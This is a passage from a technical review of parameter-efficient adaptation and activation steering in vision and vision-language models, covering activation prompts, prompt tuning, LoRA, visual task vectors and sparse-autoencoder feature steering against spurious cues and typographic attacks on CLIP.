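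Zhang and colleagues conclude that a deep offset requires more samples, but the theorem proves only that both sample sizes are sufficient, and fewer than $N_2$ might be enough. The theorem also gives little evidence on whether a hidden layer is better than the input. Its first-layer offset is added to the patch vectors before any attention, which is close to adding a pattern to the pixels, because a vision transformer normally computes those vectors from the pixels with a single linear step. An earlier analysis, *On the Role of Attention in Prompt-tuning* (2023), studied learned prompts in a model with one attention layer, so it could not compare depths.

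### Extra tokens

Another option with a transformer is to add tokens instead of changing the image's activations. In *Visual Prompt Tuning*, Jia, Tang and colleagues (2022) add learned vectors to the sequence of patch tokens and train them together with a new output layer. In the shallow version, the extra tokens enter the first layer and pass through the network with the others. In the deep version, each layer receives new tokens that replace those added at the layer before. Fifty tokens per layer in ViT-B come to 460,000 values, or 0.53 per cent of the network.

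An extra token affects different patches to different degrees, even within a single layer. *PrefixMemory-Tuning* (2025), a study of language models, writes out the effect for the closely related method of prefix tuning. If $o_i$ is the attention output for token $i$ without the extra token, $v'$ is the vector that the extra token contributes and $\alpha_i$ is the attention it receives, the new output is

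$$(1-\alpha_i)\,o_i + \alpha_i\, v'$$

A patch that gives the extra token 20 per cent of its attention keeps 80 per cent of its old output, while one that gives it 1 per cent hardly changes. An activation prompt adds the same values at its own layer for every image, so its effect can vary with the image only in the layers above. Some later methods compute new tokens for each image, as ViaPT does according to the survey *Prompt-based Adaptation in Large-scale Vision Models* (2025).

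On a ViT-B pretrained with labelled pictures, deep prompt tuning beat full fine-tuning on 20 of 24 tasks, most of which had only 1,000 training pictures. Jia and colleagues also found that tokens matter more in early layers than in late ones, which is consistent with the finding that activation prompts work better in shallow layers. Scores on everyday photographs fell 6.9 points when the learned values were moved from the first layer's input to the pixels. This drop supports working inside the network more directly than the theorem does.

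The two teams reached different conclusions about whether it is better to add an offset or append tokens. Jia and colleagues found that adding learned values to the patch vectors generally did worse than appending tokens. Zhang and colleagues, who changed a single layer of a larger network and used full training sets, found that addition did better in all three of their dataset groups. The set-ups differ too much to show which method is better in general.

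Zhang and colleagues also tested activation prompts in the original setting of Jia and colleagues, where they were 1.8 to 5.0 points less accurate than deep prompt tuning in each of four groups of tasks. They report an average lead of about three points over shallow prompt tuning, but their table lists the shallow version at 74.66 per cent on medical and satellite pictures, while Jia and colleagues reported 79.66. With the original figure, the average lead is 1.3 points. The comparison still favours prompt tuning somewhat, because Jia and colleagues chose the best number of tokens for each task, while the activation prompt used the same settings throughout.

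*Revisiting the Power of Prompt for Visual Tuning* (2024) describes visual prompt tuning as sensitive to the number of tokens and their starting values, and *Time-, Memory- and Parameter-Efficient Visual Adaptation* (2024) reports that it sometimes does worse than a linear probe. More tokens also slow the model down. With 200 tokens, Jia and colleagues measured about 140 milliseconds per image, twice the time of the unmodified network, whereas an activation prompt requires only one addition.

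### Normalisation layers and low-rank adapters

Normalisation tuning changes a few of the network's own weights, so the network is no longer frozen. A normalisation layer standardises an activation $z_d$ in channel $d$ and rescales it:

$$\gamma_d\,\frac{z_d - \mu}{\sigma} + \beta_d$$

Here $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation, taken over a batch of images in most convolutional networks and over the channels of a single token in transformers. The method trains only $\gamma_d$ and $\beta_d$.

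Zhang and colleagues prove that an activation prompt and normalisation tuning can have the same effect. In a transformer, if $\gamma_d = \sigma$, the normalisation layer only subtracts the mean and adds $\beta_d$. An activation of 3 with a mean of 1 then becomes $2 + \beta_d$, and choosing $\beta_d = 1 + \delta$ gives $3 + \delta$, the same result as an activation prompt that adds $\delta$. The equivalence requires the same offset at every position, and a mean and spread that don't vary from image to image.

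Outside this special case, the activation prompt can vary its offset across the image, which normalisation tuning cannot do, while normalisation tuning can also scale each channel and acts in every normalisation layer of the network. Zhang and colleagues consider only the first difference when they call the activation prompt the more powerful of the two. On ResNet-101, normalisation tuning reached 95.3 per cent on house numbers and 96.4 on traffic signs, against 87.3 and 90.4 for the activation prompt. Normalisation tuning has the lower average because it did badly on other datasets, such as one of the flower datasets, where it fell more than 15 points below a linear probe.

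A low-rank adapter, usually called LoRA, changes a weight matrix $W$ by adding the product of two thin matrices:

$$W + W_{\text{up}} W_{\text{down}}$$

For a matrix of 1,024 by 1,024, a rank of 10 reduces the number of trainable values from about a million to 20,480. Unlike an offset, which adds the same amount whatever the image contains, the added product has an effect that depends on the layer's input from the start. After training, the owner can merge the product into $W$, so the model runs as fast as before.

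The next table compares these methods on ViT-L/16, using the same 19 datasets. AdaptFormer adds a small trainable module beside part of each transformer block.

| Method | Trainable values (millions) | Average accuracy (%) | Seconds per training pass | Images per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 0.01 | 85.2 | 121 | 79.6 |
| Input prompting | 0.11 | 87.5 | 280 | 77.1 |
| Normalisation tuning | 0.06 | 88.5 | 285 | 79.5 |
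| Visual prompt tuning, 10 tokens | 0.25 | 88.7 | 334 | 76.4 |
| Activation prompt | 0.16 | 89.2 | 262 | 79.4 |
| LoRA, rank 10 | 1.00 | 89.5 | 363 | 79.4 |
| AdaptFormer | 0.65 | 90.7 | 289 | 23.7 |
| Full fine-tuning | 304.33 | 92.3 | 520 | 79.6 |

Zhang and colleagues rank the activation prompt roughly second to fourth in accuracy among comparable methods. Averaged over all 19 datasets, it ranks sixth of the nine methods they compare, several of which are not in this table. Training speed is a stronger argument for it than accuracy, since each pass takes less time than with any other method here except the probe.

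Gaps of a point or less are too small to rank the methods. *Adapters Strike Back* (2024) raised the average accuracy of visual prompt tuning from 72.0 to 76.4 per cent by reimplementing it with better training settings. In *Lessons and Insights from a Unifying Study of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning*, Mai, Zhang and colleagues (2024) carefully tuned every method on 19 tasks with 1,000 training pictures each. On ViT-B/16, a linear probe averaged 61.9 per cent, full fine-tuning 70.0, normalisation tuning 74.7, deep prompt tuning 75.6 and LoRA 76.5. They did not include activation prompts. Full fine-tuning ranks differently here than in the table because it overfits with so few pictures, and restricting what training can change helps prevent this.

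### Does an offset add knowledge?

Activation prompts help small models less. On ResNet-18 and ViT-Tiny, Zhang and colleagues found that activation prompts still beat input prompts but no longer beat normalisation tuning. They suggest that this is because an activation prompt mainly uses what the network learned in pretraining and adds little new knowledge, and a small network has learned less.

This is a reasonable guess, but the comparison is a weak test of it because normalisation tuning also trains very few values and depends just as much on what the network has already learned. Its advantage in small models could equally come from acting on every layer at once.

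Better evidence for such a limit comes from a much simpler setting. *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning* (2025) trained sequence models to predict tosses of coins with every possible bias, then tried to adapt them to only two kinds of coin. Learned prefix vectors improved the predictions but could not make them optimal. Changing the weights allows more because it can alter how the model updates its internal state after each toss, while the learned vectors only set the starting state.

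Jia and colleagues tested several ways of adapting a ViT-B that had been pretrained, without labels, to fill in missing parts of images. Over 19 tasks, deep prompt tuning averaged 37.2 per cent, not far above a linear probe at 28.2, while full fine-tuning reached 61.3. Training just the biases, which are constant offsets spread through all the layers, reached 56.1 per cent. Offsets can therefore draw much more out of a frozen set of connections than extra tokens did in this experiment, so the low prompt-tuning score doesn't show that the network lacked the necessary knowledge. Zhang and colleagues gained only 0.2 points by adding offsets to five layers of ViT-L/16 instead of one, but that network had been pretrained on labelled images, and a single offset already came within about three points of full fine-tuning.

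## Can a network's own activations switch it from one task to another?

An activation prompt is a vector learned by optimisation. Language model researchers found a way to get such vectors with less computation, from the activations a model already produces. They run the model under two conditions, average its activations in each, and subtract one average from the other. They can then add the difference to a hidden layer's activations while the model runs.

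### Adding a difference between averages

*Unsupervised Concept Vector Extraction for Bias Control in LLMs* (2025) calls this method difference-in-means and describes it as the most widely used way to compute a steering vector. For $N$ pairs of inputs that differ only in the property of interest, the vector and its use are

$$v = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big(h_i^+ - h_i^-\big), \qquad h' = h + \alpha v$$

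Here $h_i^+$ and $h_i^-$ are one layer's activations with and without the property, and $\alpha$ sets the strength. If the activations average (5, 2) with the property and (1, 2) without it, then $v$ is (4, 0), and adding $v$ at a strength of 0.5 changes an activation of (2, 3) to (4, 3).

The two inputs of a pair also differ in accidental ways, so most methods average over many pairs. According to *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026), Activation Addition uses one pair of prompts and Contrastive Activation Addition uses many. The user still has to choose the strength and the layer, often by trying every layer.

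The same method works in models that handle images. *SHIFT* (2026) builds vectors for an image generator from pairs of prompts such as "an elephant" and "an elephant in cyberpunk style". In *VISCOT-STEER*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) transfer a skill from one vision-language model to another. The source model, DeepEyes-7B, marks and enlarges the relevant part of a picture before it answers a question. They build one vector from its activations on 1,000 examples, recorded with and without the instruction to mark a region, and a second vector for written reasoning in the same way.

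They added these vectors to Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the model from which DeepEyes was trained. Accuracy on V*, a test of small details in large pictures, rose from 75.9 to 93.7 per cent, higher than DeepEyes itself at 88.5 per cent. On InternVL2.5-8B, from another model family, accuracy rose by 2.6 points on V* and 14.1 on a similar test. This second result is puzzling because, although Wang and colleagues resample each vector to fit the target's hidden layers, the individual values in two separately trained models have no common meaning.

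### Replacing an activation

Activation patching replaces an activation with one recorded or averaged from other runs. In the small example, patching in (5, 2) turns both (2, 3) and (7, 0) into (5, 2), but adding (4, 0) gives (6, 3) and (11, 0), which still differ. A patch therefore erases any information the activation held about the current image, while adding a vector preserves it. Anyone who patches has to find activations that encode the task and leave those that encode the image unchanged.

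A patch may also be tied to the layout of the image. By contrast, a vector that is the same for every token can be fitted at one image resolution and used unchanged at another, according to *RL Post-Training in Diffusion Transformers Is Activation Steering* (2026).

Researchers mostly patch activations to find out which parts of a network matter for an answer. *Vision-Default, Prior-Override* (2026) gives a vision-language model the same altered picture, such as a blue strawberry, with two prompts. The first asks what the picture shows, and the second asks what is normally true. If copying one component's activation from the first run into the second changes the answer from "red" to "blue", that component carries information from the picture.

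### How MAE-VQGAN takes its task from an example

In *Finding Visual Task Vectors*, Alberto Hojel and four colleagues used patching to switch a vision model between tasks. The model, MAE-VQGAN, fills in missing parts of images. Its developers trained it largely on figures from computer vision papers, which often show related pictures side by side.

The user gives the model its task as a two-by-two grid. The top row holds an example, such as a photograph and a mask that marks its main object. The bottom row holds a new photograph on the left and a blank on the right, which the model fills with a mask for the new photograph. This is called one-shot prompting because the prompt contains one example.

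Hojel and colleagues asked whether recorded activations could take the place of the example. The model has 32 transformer blocks with 16 attention heads each. The heads of a block perform attention in parallel, and each returns its own output. For block $l$, head $m$, token $k$ and task $j$, the researchers averaged the head's output over 100 prompts:

$$\mu_{i,j} = \mathbb{E}\big[h^{\,i}_{\text{task}_j}\big], \qquad i = (l, m, k)$$

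The photographs differ from prompt to prompt, so averaging removes most of their details and keeps what the prompts for one task have in common.

Some heads respond to the task much more than others. To find them, Hojel and colleagues divided the variance of a head's output between tasks by its variance within a task. Suppose one value is 1 and 3 on two segmentation prompts, and 9 and 11 on two colourisation prompts. The task averages are 2 and 10, with a variance of 16, and the variance within each task is 1, so the score is 16. (The formula in the paper puts the variance of all prompts pooled together on top, which would give 17 and could never fall below 1 for equally common tasks. The reported scores go down to 0.02, so the team presumably used the variance between tasks.)

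The highest-scoring head, in block 26, scored 2.17, and its outputs formed clear clusters by task, unlike those of the lowest-scoring heads. But a high score can be misleading. Segmentation masks have fewer colours than photographs, so a head that responds only to colour would also score well.

### Searching for the heads to patch

In language models, researchers usually look for information about the task at the last token, because the model processes text in order and that token can draw on everything before it. MAE-VQGAN doesn't process its tokens in sequence, so this information could be anywhere. Patching or leaving alone each of its 512 heads gives $2^{512}$ combinations, or about $10^{154}$. The actual search was larger because the team split each head's tokens into up to three groups (the CLS token, the new photograph and the blank quadrant), which makes 1,152 patch-or-leave choices.

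They searched with REINFORCE, a 1992 algorithm that learns from random trials. Each switch $\alpha_i$ is on with probability $\sigma(\theta_i)$, where $\sigma$ squeezes the learned number $\theta_i$ into the range from 0 to 1. If $z$ is one random setting of all the switches and $L(z)$ is the error of the resulting image, the gradient for a single switch is

$$\frac{\partial}{\partial \theta_i}\,\mathbb{E}[L] = \mathbb{E}\big[L(z)\,(\alpha_i - \sigma(\theta_i))\big]$$

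Every $\theta_i$ starts at −1, which means a 27 per cent chance of being on. In each step, the algorithm tries 32 random settings on each of 10 training images and measures the errors. It then makes each setting less likely in proportion to its error, so over many trials the settings with small errors become more likely. The algorithm doesn't need gradients through the network.

After 600 steps, the user no longer needs an example. The model receives only the new photograph, and the stored averages go into the selected positions.

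### Results on four tasks

Hojel and colleagues tested four tasks: segmenting an object, brightening a photograph whose brightness had been halved, colouring a greyscale photograph and filling in a missing square. They used 1,000 prompts from each of four sets of photographs. For segmentation, the table gives the overlap between the predicted and true object as a share of their combined area. For the other tasks, it gives the mean squared error of the pixels.

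| Method | Segmentation (higher is better) | Low light (lower is better) | Colourisation (lower is better) | Inpainting (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-shot prompt, no patching | 0.338 | 0.685 | 0.618 | 0.550 |
| Patching random positions | 0.170 | 3.000 | 3.025 | 2.350 |
| Patching the highest-scoring positions | 0.150 | 4.875 | 4.250 | 3.900 |
| Causal mediation analysis | 0.230 | 0.825 | 0.895 | 1.750 |
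| Greedy random search | 0.320 | 0.600 | 0.555 | 0.580 |
| REINFORCE, same positions for all tasks | 0.325 | 0.492 | 0.502 | 0.558 |
| REINFORCE, separate positions for each task | 0.353 | 0.458 | 0.453 | 0.480 |

Causal mediation analysis, a method from work on language models, measures the effect of each position separately and keeps the best quarter of them. Its poor results suggest that the positions work in combination. Greedy random search starts from the best of 100 random settings and flips one switch at a time. The variance score identifies heads that distinguish the tasks, but it is a very poor guide to what to patch.

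REINFORCE with separate positions beats the one-shot prompt on all four tasks, but the segmentation gain depends on which version of the method is used. For each task, the row shows the better result from two versions, one that patches individual tokens and one that patches groups. The version that patches groups scores 0.338 on segmentation, the same as the prompt, but keeps almost all of the gains on the other three tasks.

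The comparison also favours the task vectors because they draw on far more data. The prompt contains one example, whereas the averages come from 100 prompts and the search uses 10 images with known answers. When the researchers put an example back into the grid alongside the task vectors, inpainting improved slightly and the other three tasks got slightly worse, so the example added little to what the vectors already supplied.

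The segmentation score also depends on which part of the network is patched. Patching only the encoder (the first 24 blocks) gave an average score of 0.13, patching only the decoder (the last eight) gave 0.31, and patching both gave 0.33. Hojel and colleagues conclude that both parts are essential, but the decoder accounts for most of the effect.

Leaving out the example reduces the computation for each image by 22.5 per cent. However, the search for each task takes 600 steps of 320 runs each, or 192,000 runs. If each of these uses 77.5 per cent as much computation as a normal run, the method saves computation overall only after about 660,000 images.

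### Selecting a task the model already has

MAE-VQGAN could already perform all four tasks from an example before patching, so its visual task vectors select a task rather than add a new one. This is clearest in the version that uses the same positions for every task, where the user only has to swap the stored averages to change the task.

Other models that learn from examples in the image may be even less flexible. *Quo Vadis, Visual In-Context Learning?* (Halady, Wei and colleagues, 2026) tested six of them on 106 combinations of task and dataset, and concluded that most use the example only to choose among tasks they were trained on. For instance, when Painter was given dark, noisy medical images and an example of noise removal, it brightened the images, which was one of its training tasks.

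Halady and colleagues count MAE-VQGAN as an exception because it draws more on the example itself. It was the only model that had any real ability to flip an image horizontally. It still failed at estimating depth, with larger errors than copying the example's answer would give. Hojel and colleagues tested only tasks that the model could already do. A vector that made it estimate depth successfully would be evidence that patching can do more than replace an example.

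They came closest to a new task by combining vectors. They added the average activations for inpainting to those for segmentation, then subtracted those for copying an image, to get a vector for segmenting a damaged photograph. The masks had fewer holes than those made with the segmentation vector alone, but the evidence is a few pictures, and the model could already do each part of the combined task separately.

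### Task vectors in vision-language models

In models that answer in words, a single vector may be enough to switch the task. Luo, Darrell and Bar (2024), in *Vision-Language Models Create Cross-Modal Task Representations*, gave such models five written examples of a task, such as "Greece: Athens" for naming capitals. They recorded the activation at one token near the end of the prompt and patched it into a run on a picture, such as a flag, with no other statement of the task. The table gives the average accuracy over six tasks. Always giving the most common answer would score 14 per cent.

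| Model | Written examples in the prompt (%) | Written examples, patched (%) | Picture examples in the prompt (%) | Picture examples, patched (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-v1.5 | 18 | 32 | – | – |
| Mantis-Fuyu | 9 | 31 | 18 | 20 |
| Idefics2 | 18 | 51 | 43 | 31 |

When the prompt gave written examples and the question was a picture, the models often described the picture instead of applying the task. Patching made them apply it. However, Idefics2 did worse with activations patched from picture examples than with the same examples in the prompt, so patching is not always better than prompting.

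Luo and colleagues also took the vector from the language model on which a vision-language model was built. For Idefics2, this gave 52 per cent accuracy, so the later training on images had left the representation of these tasks largely intact. Patching could also override a task stated in the prompt. When the patched question conflicted with the prompt's question about the same picture, Idefics2 followed the patched one 36 per cent of the time, compared with 9 per cent when the researchers put that question in the system prompt (the standing instructions that precede a conversation). They used GPT-4o to check whether each answer attempted the new task, but not whether it was correct.

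Other researchers use patching to give a model more examples than its prompt can hold. *Differentially Private Multimodal In-Context Learning* (2026) describes Multimodal Task Vectors, a 2024 method that averages head activations over many examples and uses REINFORCE to choose the heads, much as Hojel and colleagues did. In *Where and What Matters* (2025), Ma, Gou and colleagues instead compare each head's output with and without examples in the prompt and keep the 64 heads that change most. For each head, they sort the recorded activations into 16 clusters and use REINFORCE to pick the best cluster centre, which preserves differences that a single average would blur.

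This cut the time to find the heads from 6,000 seconds to 88. On VizWiz, a set of questions about photographs taken by blind people, Qwen-VL-7B scored 58.3 per cent with the new method, compared with 45.6 with the older one, 42.0 with four examples in the prompt and 35.2 with none. On OK-VQA, where questions require outside knowledge, the new method scored only 4.2 points higher than a prompt with no examples. As with MAE-VQGAN, the task vectors drew on more examples than the prompt did, 100 compared with at most four.

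### Does steering recreate the natural computation?

In *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026) tested whether a successful steering vector puts a model into the same state it would reach if it received the task in the ordinary way. They used two language models, Qwen and Llama. One task was translation from English to Spanish. They wrote prompts with ten correct examples, such as "dog" with "perro" and "cat" with "gato", and shuffled versions in which the same answers were paired with the wrong words.

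They then tried to restore the right answer in the shuffled run. As a reference, they overwrote the last token's activation with the one from the correct prompt, in a chosen block and every later block. The table shows how much of the resulting improvement each smaller change achieved, measured by how strongly the model preferred the right answer. The steering vector averages the outputs of selected heads over 45 correct prompts.

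| Change to the shuffled run | Qwen, past tense (%) | Llama, translation (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Natural activation, in the chosen block only | 1.4 | −1.5 |
| Steering vector, scaled to the natural change | 0.7 | 1.7 |
| Steering vector at its usual strength | 54.4 | 82.4 |

The usual vector was 77 times as large as the median natural difference between correct and shuffled runs in Qwen, and 26 times as large in Llama. At natural size it had almost no effect. Direction still mattered in Llama, where equally large vectors in four other directions had little effect or made things worse. In Qwen, three other directions taken from real activations worked at least as well as the intended one, at 61 to 67 per cent, and a random direction reached 17.5 per cent. These results are a reason to be cautious about steering results that lack comparison vectors of the same size.

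Shih and colleagues also found an edit that did change the state the model worked from. They trained a model to solve puzzles by writing down the state after each move, then changed its internal representation of one written state without changing the text. The model applied the next move to the edited state in 80 per cent of cases for one puzzle and 91 per cent for another, compared with about 2 per cent for random edits of the same kind.

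The study covers one task and one layer per model, both chosen because steering worked well there, and it changes only the last token. The choice of layer may explain part of the result, because an early layer may not contain the task yet. Shih and colleagues intervened at blocks 7 and 8, whereas Luo and colleagues found that Idefics2 forms a recognisable summary of the task only about halfway through its layers. When they patched a natural activation into a single layer there, accuracy rose from 1 to 51 per cent.

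Nobody has shown the same mismatch in size for visual task vectors. Hojel and colleagues patch averages of real activations, so the individual values are unlikely to be many times too large, but their combination may still never occur in a normal run. Patching the same kind of averages into random positions raised the error on dark photographs from 0.685 to 3.000, so realistic values are not enough to keep the computation intact. Hojel and colleagues judged success by the finished image, which does not show whether the later blocks work as they would after a real example.

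## How precisely can single features inside a vision model be steered?

A steering vector made by subtracting the average activation of one set of images from that of another contains everything that differs between the two sets. If most of the pictures with water also show boats, a vector meant to strengthen water will strengthen boats too. A sparse autoencoder allows finer steering. This second network rewrites an activation of the frozen model as a sum of a few features, so a user can change one feature and leave the others alone.

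### From an activation to a few features

Single neurons are poor units for this purpose because one neuron often responds to several unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder therefore has many more features than the activation has numbers. Its encoder turns the activation $x$ into a list of feature strengths $f$, and its decoder rebuilds the activation from them:

$$f = \max\big(W_{\text{enc}}(x-b) + b_{\text{enc}},\, 0\big), \qquad \hat x = \sum_j f_j n_j + b$$

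Here $n_j$ is the direction that belongs to feature $j$, and $b$ is a constant close to the average activation. Training requires no labels and minimises

$$\lVert x - \hat x\rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_j f_j$$

The first term penalises errors in the rebuilt activation, and the second pushes most strengths to zero. Some versions keep only the $k$ largest strengths. People usually work out what a feature stands for by looking at the images that activate it most.

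Suppose an activation has two numbers and the autoencoder has three features: fur with direction (1, 0), water with (0, 1) and writing with (0.6, 0.8). The constants are zero. A picture of a cat with a word written on it gives the activation (2.7, 0.8), and the encoder returns strengths of 2 for fur, 0 for water and 1 for writing. The decoder rebuilds (2.6, 0.8), which leaves an error of (0.1, 0).

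| Change | Strengths | Rebuilt activation | Rebuilt activation plus the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2, 0, 1 | (2.6, 0.8) | (2.7, 0.8) |
| Raise fur | 3, 0, 1 | (3.6, 0.8) | (3.7, 0.8) |
| Lower writing | 2, 0, 0.5 | (2.3, 0.4) | (2.4, 0.4) |
| Remove writing | 2, 0, 0 | (2.0, 0) | (2.1, 0) |

A user who passes on the rebuilt activation loses whatever the autoencoder failed to capture, unless they add the error back. This loss can be serious. In *Beyond Interpretability*, Chatzoudis, Li and colleagues (2025) replaced CLIP's final CLS token with its rebuilt version without changing any features. Accuracy on Tiny-ImageNet, a set of small photographs, fell from 56.6 to 36.3 per cent.

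### What share of CLIP's features can be steered?

Joseph, Suresh and colleagues (2025), in *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders*, trained autoencoders on every layer of CLIP ViT-B/32, which cuts images into patches 32 pixels wide. Each autoencoder represents the 768 numbers in a token with 49,152 features.

To measure how well a feature can be steered, they set it to a fixed strength in every patch and compared CLIP's probabilities for 5,000 words before and after. If $P_i(v)$ and $\tilde P_i(v)$ are the two probabilities of word $v$ for image $i$, the score averages the squared changes over all images in the set $I$:

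$$S_f = \frac{1}{|I|}\sum_{i}\sum_{v}\big(\tilde P_i(v) - P_i(v)\big)^2$$

If steering spreads all the probability evenly over $n$ words that had almost none before, the score is about $1/n$. A feature that moves all of CLIP's probability to one such word scores about 1, and a feature that spreads it evenly over ten scores about 0.1.

Joseph and colleagues counted a feature as steerable if it scored above 0.1. In the last layer, 1,322 of 12,000 sampled features (11 per cent) were steerable. About 100 of these, including one for dragons, moved all the probability to a single word. Across the deeper layers, 10 to 15 per cent of features were steerable.

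A similar share of single neurons passed the test. The sampled features could reach about 550 of the 5,000 words and the sampled neurons only about 50, but the sample contained 64 times as many features as neurons. The autoencoder's advantage here is that it offers more features than there are neurons, since a single feature is no more likely to be steerable than a single neuron.

The score also does not account for meaning, so a feature that raises "carrot" and "organization" equally scores the same as one that raises two words for the same thing. Joseph and colleagues used a strength of 150, beyond which nothing changed, and this extreme value may put the network in a state that no real image produces. The score is therefore a better measure of what a feature can force CLIP to answer than of fine control.

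### Removing a misleading cue

In a more practical test, Joseph and colleagues examined whether removing features can correct a model's mistakes. They used two datasets with misleading cues. In CelebA, the model classifies celebrities as male or female, and the misleading cue is blond hair. In Waterbirds, the model distinguishes water birds from land birds, and the misleading cue is the background.

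They looked for features that were stronger on average in training pictures with the cue than in those without it, and set them to zero in one layer at a time. They used validation pictures to choose the threshold for this difference. Under the strict rule, they chose the threshold that gave the best accuracy both overall and in the worst group, where a group is a combination of class and cue. A looser rule let accuracy in other groups fall by up to 4 per cent if the worst group improved.

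| Test | Unchanged model (%) | Strict rule (%) | Looser rule (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA, worst group | 77.8 | 81.1 (layers 7 and 8) | 86.7 (layer 9) |
| CelebA, overall | 92.8 | 93.6 | 94.7 |
| Waterbirds, worst group | 22.4 | 24.6 (layer 2) | 36.6 (layer 5) |
| Waterbirds, overall | 68.8 | 69.0 | 70.1 |

Removing random features had almost no effect, so the choice of features mattered. Removing neurons selected by the same method as the chosen features helped much less. Under the strict rule, removing neurons raised worst-group accuracy on CelebA to 78.9 per cent at best and did not improve it on Waterbirds.

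However, the gains under the strict rule are small. CelebA's worst-group accuracies differ by multiples of 0.56 points, which is consistent with a group of 180 pictures, so the improvement is about six more pictures classified correctly. The table also shows the best result from 12 layers and several autoencoders, which makes the method look better. Even the best worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds is well below the 50 per cent expected from guessing, so CLIP still relies heavily on the background.

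Joseph and colleagues conclude that the middle layers work best. This fits CelebA better than Waterbirds, where the best layer under the strict rule was the third of twelve. They suggest that a background spread across the image is easier to separate in early layers, before it mixes with other features, while a local detail such as hair is easier to separate in later ones. Two datasets are too few to test this explanation.

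### Misleading text in images

CLIP can recognize written words in images to some extent, so if someone writes "tiger" on a photograph of something else, CLIP may label it a tiger. Researchers call this a typographic attack.

To counter typographic attacks, Joseph and colleagues added writing to ImageNet photographs and looked for features in the last layer that became stronger. They also included features with similar directions, and set 495 of the autoencoder's 49,152 features to zero. On three sets of attacked pictures, accuracy rose from 66 to 72 per cent, from 63 to 67 and from 54 to 79. An earlier defence, Defense-Prefix, which puts a learned token before each class name in CLIP's text encoder, reached 73, 66 and 83 per cent. The autoencoder alone did better only on the second set, by one point. Together, the two defences reached 73, 67 and 88 per cent.

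Removing the features lowered accuracy on ordinary ImageNet pictures by 0.7 points. This average over many classes could hide larger drops for street signs or menus, where writing helps identify the object.

In *Seeing Through Circuits*, Żukowska, Stammer and colleagues (2026) look for the route the misleading text takes through the network. They define a circuit as a small set of connections between the network's components that is enough to produce a given behaviour. They run CLIP on a picture with writing and on the same picture without it. Then they replace the activations on each connection in turn with those from the second run, and drop the connection if the answer barely changes.

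For each component in the remaining circuit, they average the difference between its normalised activations with and without writing. This gives a direction $v$ for each patch, which they remove from the activation $h$ while the model runs:

$$h' = h - \alpha\,\max(c, 0)\,v, \qquad c = \frac{\langle h, v\rangle}{\lVert v\rVert^2}$$

The strength $\alpha$ determines how much of the direction is left. Removing a direction is less selective than setting a feature to zero. In the cat example, $v$ = (0.6, 0.8) and $\alpha = 1$ give $c = 2.26$, and the activation changes from (2.7, 0.8) to about (1.34, −1.01). Setting the writing feature to zero gave (2.1, 0) instead. Because the directions for fur and writing overlap, removing the whole writing direction also removes some of the fur.

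The next table shows the averages over attacks with 13 words. Attack success is the share of pictures that CLIP labels with the misleading word.

| Position of the writing | Attack success (%) | Accuracy on attacked pictures (%) | Accuracy on clean pictures (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large text on the picture | 39.1 → 2.8 | 34.7 → 50.0 | 57.0 → 55.8 |
| Small text on the picture | 39.4 → 1.6 | 34.7 → 49.1 | 57.1 → 55.7 |
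| Text in a frame (bezel) | 39.5 → 3.1 | 34.4 → 45.0 | 57.1 → 49.9 |

The method is better at preventing the wrong answer than at restoring the right one. For text on the picture, it recovers about two thirds of the accuracy lost to the attack. For text in a frame, it recovers less than half, and accuracy on clean pictures drops by more than seven points. Random circuits of the same size did not give the same protection. Żukowska and colleagues built their circuits for these 13 words, so the averages don't show how well the defence handles other words.

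They also tried the method on image search in which an attacker inserts words related to danger into captions. Suppressing circuits for guns cut the retrieval rate of manipulated items from 11.7 per cent to between 4.9 and 5.7 per cent. Average search quality stayed the same or improved slightly.

### Amplifying all the active features

The corrections so far require examples with and without the unwanted cue. Chatzoudis and colleagues avoid this with a method called VS2, which strengthens every active feature of CLIP's final CLS token. Let $D$ be the decoder, $\gamma$ the factor that multiplies the features and $\lambda$ the strength of the change. The new activation is

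$$x' = x + \lambda\big(D(\gamma f) - D(f)\big)$$

The method then rescales $x'$ to the length of $x$. The autoencoder learns from unlabelled pictures of the kind that CLIP will classify. Substituting the decoder's formula gives

$$x' = x + \alpha(x - b) + \alpha(\hat x - x), \qquad \alpha = \lambda(\gamma - 1)$$

The first change moves the activation away from the average $b$, which emphasizes whatever makes the image unusual. The second is the reconstruction error, multiplied by $\alpha$. The best settings for CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, are $\gamma = 1.5$ and $\lambda = 2.1$, which give $\alpha = 1.05$. These settings roughly double the activation's distance from the average before rescaling.

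| Dataset | ViT-B/32 (%) | ViT-B/16 (%) | ViT-L/14 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 61.1 → 64.5 (+3.5) | 64.0 → 68.1 (+4.1) | 72.5 → 74.1 (+1.6) |
| CUB-200 (bird species) | 51.8 → 52.7 (+0.9) | 55.1 → 56.1 (+1.1) | 62.5 → 64.3 (+1.8) |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 56.6 → 58.1 (+1.5) | 61.1 → 62.9 (+1.8) | 72.6 → 73.5 (+0.9) |

Chatzoudis and colleagues expected smaller gains on ViT-L/14, the largest of the three models, because it is more accurate to begin with. Results on two datasets matched this expectation, but the bird species improved most on the large model. On six more datasets, ViT-B/32 gained between 0.5 and 3.0 points.

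These results provide little evidence about the value of the individual features. If the autoencoder rebuilt every activation perfectly, the last term of the formula would vanish and VS2 would need only the average activation. The main comparison does not include this simpler method, so the features may contribute nothing to the gains.

Averages also hide changes in single classes. ViT-B/32's accuracy on CIFAR-100 rose from 55 to 80 per cent for tractors and from 35 to 58 per cent for forests. It fell for some other classes, but these drops were smaller than the largest gains.

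A badly matched autoencoder can lower a vision model's accuracy. Chatzoudis and colleagues trained one on CIFAR-100, CUB-200 and Tiny-ImageNet together and used it on all nine datasets. ViT-B/32's accuracy at identifying aircraft models fell from 24.9 to 18.6 per cent. Its accuracy on the bird species in CUB-200 also fell, by 2.9 percentage points, even though the autoencoder had trained on pictures of them. The autoencoder's reconstruction error for birds was almost twice what it would have been if it had always returned the average.

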